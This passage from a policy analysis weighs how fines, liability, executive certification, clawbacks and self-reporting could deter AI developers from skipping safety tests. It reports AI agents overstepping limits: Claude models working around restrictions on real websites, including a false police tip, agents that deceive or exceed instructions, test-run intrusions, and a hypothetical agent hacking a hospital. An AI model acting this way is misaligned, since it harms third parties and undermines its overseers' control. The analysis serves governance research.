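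The company also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another scandal so soon after the Hugging Face hack could have driven customers away. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have delayed the company by only a month or two.

Staff probably also acted partly out of conviction. They could have argued that the tests were inconclusive, as OpenAI had argued about autonomy in February, or released the model with a warning, but they accepted the bad result. But OpenAI had a safety framework in both February and September. Between those dates, it had a serious accident and came under investigation, which probably made a bad test result harder to dismiss. The two models also had different problems, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these changes mattered.

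### Why Anthropic disclosed its incidents

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic said the models had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

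Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The delay suggests that Anthropic's monitoring was too slow, even if the company responded seriously once it understood the problem.

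SB 53 probably did not require this disclosure either, because the known incidents did not injure anyone. But on October 1, Bonta's office announced its subpoena of OpenAI and said it was monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Anthropic made its announcement eight days later. The company may have been planning it for weeks, but it had good reason to expect questions.

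Anthropic also had reputational reasons to disclose the incidents. The owners of the affected websites had their own records, and Anthropic would have looked worse if an owner had revealed an incident first. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, so an apparent cover-up would have hurt it more than it would hurt most companies.

The suspension is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the disclosure is. Anthropic applied it to every internal evaluation, not just the ones that had gone wrong, and gave up a realistic way to test agents that customers will use on the internet. A company worried only about publicity could have announced a narrower change. But Anthropic could easily reverse the suspension, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it remains in place.

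Both companies acted in the months after the Hugging Face hack, when regulators, customers and journalists were watching closely. A costly delay during a quieter period, over a problem outsiders were unlikely to discover, would be much stronger evidence that internal checks work without outside pressure. Such delays may already have happened, but companies rarely announce that they missed a launch date for safety reasons. An outside reviewer with regular access to launch decisions could count these delays and the times managers overruled safety staff.

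## Which findings carry over to frontier AI?

Most evidence on compliance programs and penalties comes from factories, banks and the accounts of public companies. Frontier AI differs from these settings in how clear the rules are, who can detect a breach, how often breaches happen, how much a company gains by releasing first, and how large the harm could be. Most of these differences make deterrence harder, but they do not all weaken the same findings.

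### Vague rules and hidden breaches

The US paper mills cut their violations after a state fined one of them. Their permits had numerical limits, so a manager could read a meter and know whether the mill was breaking the law. A frontier developer's promises are often vaguer, and its staff can honestly disagree about whether the company has kept them. The finding about the mills therefore carries over well to clear duties, such as publishing a report by a certain date, but poorly to vague promises. Vagueness probably weakens individual liability more than company fines, because an executive can claim to have read the promise differently.

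Courts could make the rules clearer over time. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case over a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend skipping a cheap test by showing that its rivals skip it too. But a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

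Outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, but they can't see whether an AI developer ran a test. Sometimes the developer itself misses the problem. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its test runs after the Hugging Face hack and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

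Fines alone should therefore deter frontier developers less than they deterred the mills, and the findings on independent auditors and whistleblower rewards matter more. Smoke from a mill disperses, but a developer usually keeps logs of its training runs and tests, so an auditor with access can check a decision made months earlier.

### Rare decisions and a race to release

Research on internal hotlines is a poor guide to launch decisions, because a developer releases only a few major models a year, whereas a factory can break a limit every day. Most of the reports that Stubben and Welch studied concerned human resources, where similar problems recur in every department. A program that catches many small offenses by staff may do nothing about a single decision by the chief executive. The hotline evidence carries over better to repeated problems that a company can count and learn from, such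 as failures to contain test agents.

Rare breaches also make it hard to tell whether a penalty works. There are only about a dozen developers, so researchers could wait many years for enough cases to do a study like the one on the mills. But in such a small industry, every developer would hear about the first serious fine, so one case might have a wide effect.

Competition raises the gain from a breach, so a penalty large enough to deter a mill may be too small to deter an AI developer. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company might prefer to slow down but fears that its rivals would take advantage if it slowed alone. Elon Musk has said he was "dragging [his] feet on AI and humanoid robotics" until he decided that the technology would come whether or not he took part.

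The race also weakens the comparison with the nuclear industry, where most utilities did not compete for customers. It is a further reason for rules that bind every developer, since a company loses less by delaying when its rivals must delay too.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

The evidence on liability after harm, including the finding about New England bankers, carries over only to losses that somebody can pay for. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No developer could pay for an AI disaster as costly as the pandemic, and adding its executives' savings would make almost no difference. In the worst case, there might be no court left to hear the claims.

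For larger losses, the law has to penalize skipping the test, whether or not a disaster follows. Legislators can do this without knowing the exact risk, just as they can ban running red lights without estimating the harm from every possible crash.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one, partly because lawsuits cannot make a company pay more than it has. They still want lawsuits to fill gaps, since regulators can be slow or too close to the industry.

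Friedman would extend liability further by making the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible company could not. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, so each would have a reason to become safer and to monitor its rivals. One objection is that a company might take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend all its own money first. A harder problem is that companies may be unable to monitor each other closely because they guard their secrets. The whole industry might also be unable to pay for the largest disasters.

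The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a US nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm. They suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI companies to seek federal certification and document their decisions about risk. Such a cap would remove any deterrent effect of liability above that amount, so it would be worthwhile only if the certifier could tell real precautions from paperwork.

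### When no person has a guilty mind

Suppose an AI agent at Tarn hacks a hospital during a test, although nobody told it to or expected it to. If an employee had done this for Tarn's benefit, prosecutors could charge the company. But the agent is not an employee, and the law does not recognize it as having a guilty mind, so there may be no crime to charge Tarn with.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat the AI as if it were an employee and infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe calls this an elegant fix but doubts that prosecutors could easily prove a pattern. He also objects that, under this approach, the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt.

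Slabe proposes a new crime of failing to prevent harm. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The company developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe modeled this on a British offense created in 2023. Under that offense, a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version goes further because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone committed an underlying crime.

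Under such a law, OpenAI might have had to explain why its precautions were reasonable even though staff had seen agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face hack. Slabe says a prosecution would become a public trial of the safeguards. But if the damage fell below the law's threshold, the case would not reach trial.

The proposal has other weaknesses. It makes the company prove that it was careful, which is the main question. Slabe defends this on the grounds that the company holds the evidence, but US courts might see it as relieving prosecutors of their duty to prove every element of a crime. The defense could also reward cosmetic compliance if judges accepted a well-written policy as a reasonable precaution. The offense applies to the company, so an executive who ordered the test might bear the penalty only as a shareholder.

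Strict liability, which the law professor Gabriel Weil favors for AI developers, would avoid arguments about precautions. Slabe is sympathetic to using it for compensation, but thinks convicting a careful company would weaken the stigma of conviction and discourage useful work.

The more serious problem with Slabe's offense is that it applies only after harm. He also cites a law without this limit, which makes it a federal crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case of this kind in 2024. A similar AI offense could apply before any agent hurt anyone. Prosecutors would still need to prove a guilty mind, but they could look for it in the people who neglected the program instead of in the agent.

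### Fines scaled to revenue

A fine set as a share of revenue, like the EU's 3% maximum, grows with the company, so inflation and rapid growth do not make it trivial. The best support for such fines comes from studies showing that companies respond to liability in general. The mills complied more after a fine, and factories polluted more when their parent companies gained protection from cleanup costs. Neither study tested a fine scaled to revenue.

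The most likely failure is that the maximum fine rises while the chance of paying it stays low. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A developer with a powerful internal model and few customers would face a low maximum fine, even if its model could do more damage than a rival's popular chatbot.

### A signature from a named executive

Under a certification rule, an executive signs a statement about the company and can be punished if it is false. The main precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 302 requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify that the company's filings contain no material misstatements. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) explains that these officers must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the board's audit committee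 about serious weaknesses. A separate section makes knowingly false certification a crime.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused this was weak. Kellogg Insight's *Beneficial or Detrimental Legislation?* (2009) describes research by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, who found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Act but did more to raise profits in ways that are harder to detect, such as cutting research. Chief executives also made fewer risky investments. Lys acknowledged that the FBI had begun arresting executives very publicly at the same time, which may have frightened them more than the new law.

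Studies of certification alone have mixed results. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* links a 2002 SEC order requiring certification to less inflation of earnings, but under only one of two measures. Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, reports on another study, which found that certification did not sway investors because they had already worked out which companies' numbers were good.

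SEC enforcement against false certifications has been weak. In *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg count fewer than two dozen cases from 2020 through 2024. Most of the executives the SEC has pursued worked at small companies, and in more than twenty years it has never brought a case solely over a careless certification.

Criminal cases have been difficult too. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth in the first attempt to convict a chief executive of false certification, according to New England Biz Law Update (2005). A federal task force won corporate fraud convictions against 1,236 people, including 53 chief financial officers. Plourd reports in CFO magazine that only three of those officers were convicted of violating the Act directly. Prosecutors usually had other fraud charges available, so the low number does not prove that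 certification deterred nobody.

For a frontier developer, the most likely failure is a certificate too vague to prove false. Almost anyone could safely sign "We tested the model appropriately," but it would be much riskier to sign "The final version of this model completed the biological weapons test on March 3" without checking. A precise certificate would also help with divided knowledge, because the executive would have to ask the people who ran the test.

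### Pay that the company can take back

Like UK banks, a developer could cancel an executive's deferred pay after a violation or reclaim pay the executive has already received (a clawback).

Clawbacks seem to change conduct, though not always for the better. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared 236 US companies that had voluntarily adopted them with 236 similar companies that had not. The adopters manipulated their accounts less, but they cut spending on things like research to raise short-term profits, so total manipulation did not fall. The shift was concentrated in companies with strong growth prospects or short-term investors, where executives are under the most pressure to meet targets.

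An SEC rule finalized in October 2022 requires all listed companies to have a policy for recovering bonuses after they correct their accounts. Companies that previously had no such policy hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees, according to a working paper described in Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). They did not raise chief executives' pay to compensate for the new risk, contrary to what Admati and colleagues' model might suggest.

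Companies have rarely recovered pay from executives. In the first half of 2026, 57 companies reported checking whether executives owed anything, and four disclosed recovering pay (Ervine 2026, *Clawbacks*). Some of the others may have found that the accounting error had not affected anyone's bonus. In 2025, Macy's recovered $600,000 after misclassifying more than $150 million in delivery expenses.

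The SEC's rule has a clear trigger because a company must announce when it is correcting its accounts. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so the most likely failure is that the board never declares a violation, especially if the executive is a founder who controls the board. Using an outside auditor's finding as the trigger would help.

Research on voluntary clawbacks also suggests that an executive who would lose pay for releasing an untested model might run it inside the company instead, where it could still do harm. In that research, the shift to conduct that clawbacks don't cover was strongest at fast-growing companies, and frontier developers are growing fast.

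### Lower penalties for prompt self-reporting

Under its self-reporting policy, the Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. The company may still have to give up the money it saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that could cause serious harm do not qualify.

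Companies mostly used the policy to report minor problems. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that 91.5% of self-reported violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the agency found through normal enforcement. In one set of 600 self-reported violations, 511 seem to have come from the telephone company GTE, which had not told local authorities about batteries containing acid.

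*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterward, but the evidence for this came only from facilities with clean records. A similar policy for AI might help careful developers improve but do little about careless ones.

Leniency seems to work better against cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) covers 20 years of US cases, and its results fit the view that leniency improves both detection and deterrence. But a developer that skips a test alone has no partner who might confess first. Its employees could create the same pressure if the company lost its penalty discount when one of them reported the violation before it did.

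The Justice Department adopted a leniency policy for almost all corporate crimes in March 2026. A company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can avoid charges and fines unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But breaking a safety framework under California's SB 53 is not a federal crime, and a 75% discount on the state's $1 million maximum penalty would save a developer only $750,000. The most likely problem with such a policy for AI is that companies would report late paperwork but not a skipped test.

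### A three-month delay

Larch, an imaginary company larger than Tarn, is worth $100 billion and has annual revenue of $10 billion. Its chief executive owns 1% of the shares. Completing a legally required safety test would delay a new model by three months, and a rival's head start would cost Larch $2 billion in value. Skipping the test therefore saves the executive $20 million in stock and earns them a $5 million bonus, for a total of $25 million. Assume that this total already allows for the effect of a possible accident on the share price, and that the authorities have a 10% chance of proving that Larch skipped the test.

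| Design | Executive's expected loss from launching now | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of revenue ($300 million) | $300,000 | Launch |
| Precise certificate that the test is complete | 3% chance of prison | Probably delay |
| $150 million of pay that Larch must cancel after a proven breach | $15 million | Launch |
| Half off the fine for prompt self-reporting | $300,000, by staying silent | Launch |

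The revenue-based fine fails to deter the executive because they bear only 1% of it. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach $25 billion to cancel out their gain. Even if detection were certain, it would have to reach $2.5 billion, a quarter of Larch's revenue.

The certificate changes the choice because the executive must now lie to launch. The table assumes a 30% chance of conviction if the breach is discovered, which makes the overall chance of prison 3%. The launch is worthwhile only to someone who considers prison less bad than losing about $830 million. With a vague certificate and a 1% chance of conviction, that figure rises to $25 billion, and the threat of prison is weak. The law must also forbid an untested launch. If it required only an honest statement, the executive could admit in the certificate that the test was incomplete and launch anyway.

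The reclaimable pay is almost large enough to make the executive delay. If outside audits raised the chance of detection to 40%, the executive would expect to lose $60 million and would delay. But if Larch's board could choose whether to cancel the pay, and did so only one time in five, the expected loss would fall to $12 million.

The discount for self-reporting does not help here, because reporting would certainly cost Larch $150 million, while silence has an expected cost of $30 million. A full waiver would make reporting worthwhile, but only after Larch had launched and kept its $2 billion. If Larch also had to give up that gain, the executive would again stay silent. The discount is more useful when staff skip a test by mistake and the executive learns of it later, because the executive did not plan the breach for profit.

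The result also depends on whether Larch's rivals have to complete the same test. If they did, and the delay therefore cost Larch only $200 million, the executive would gain $7 million by launching early ($2 million in stock and the $5 million bonus). The threat of losing $150 million in pay would then be enough to make the executive wait, even with a 10% chance of detection, but the 3% fine would still be too small.
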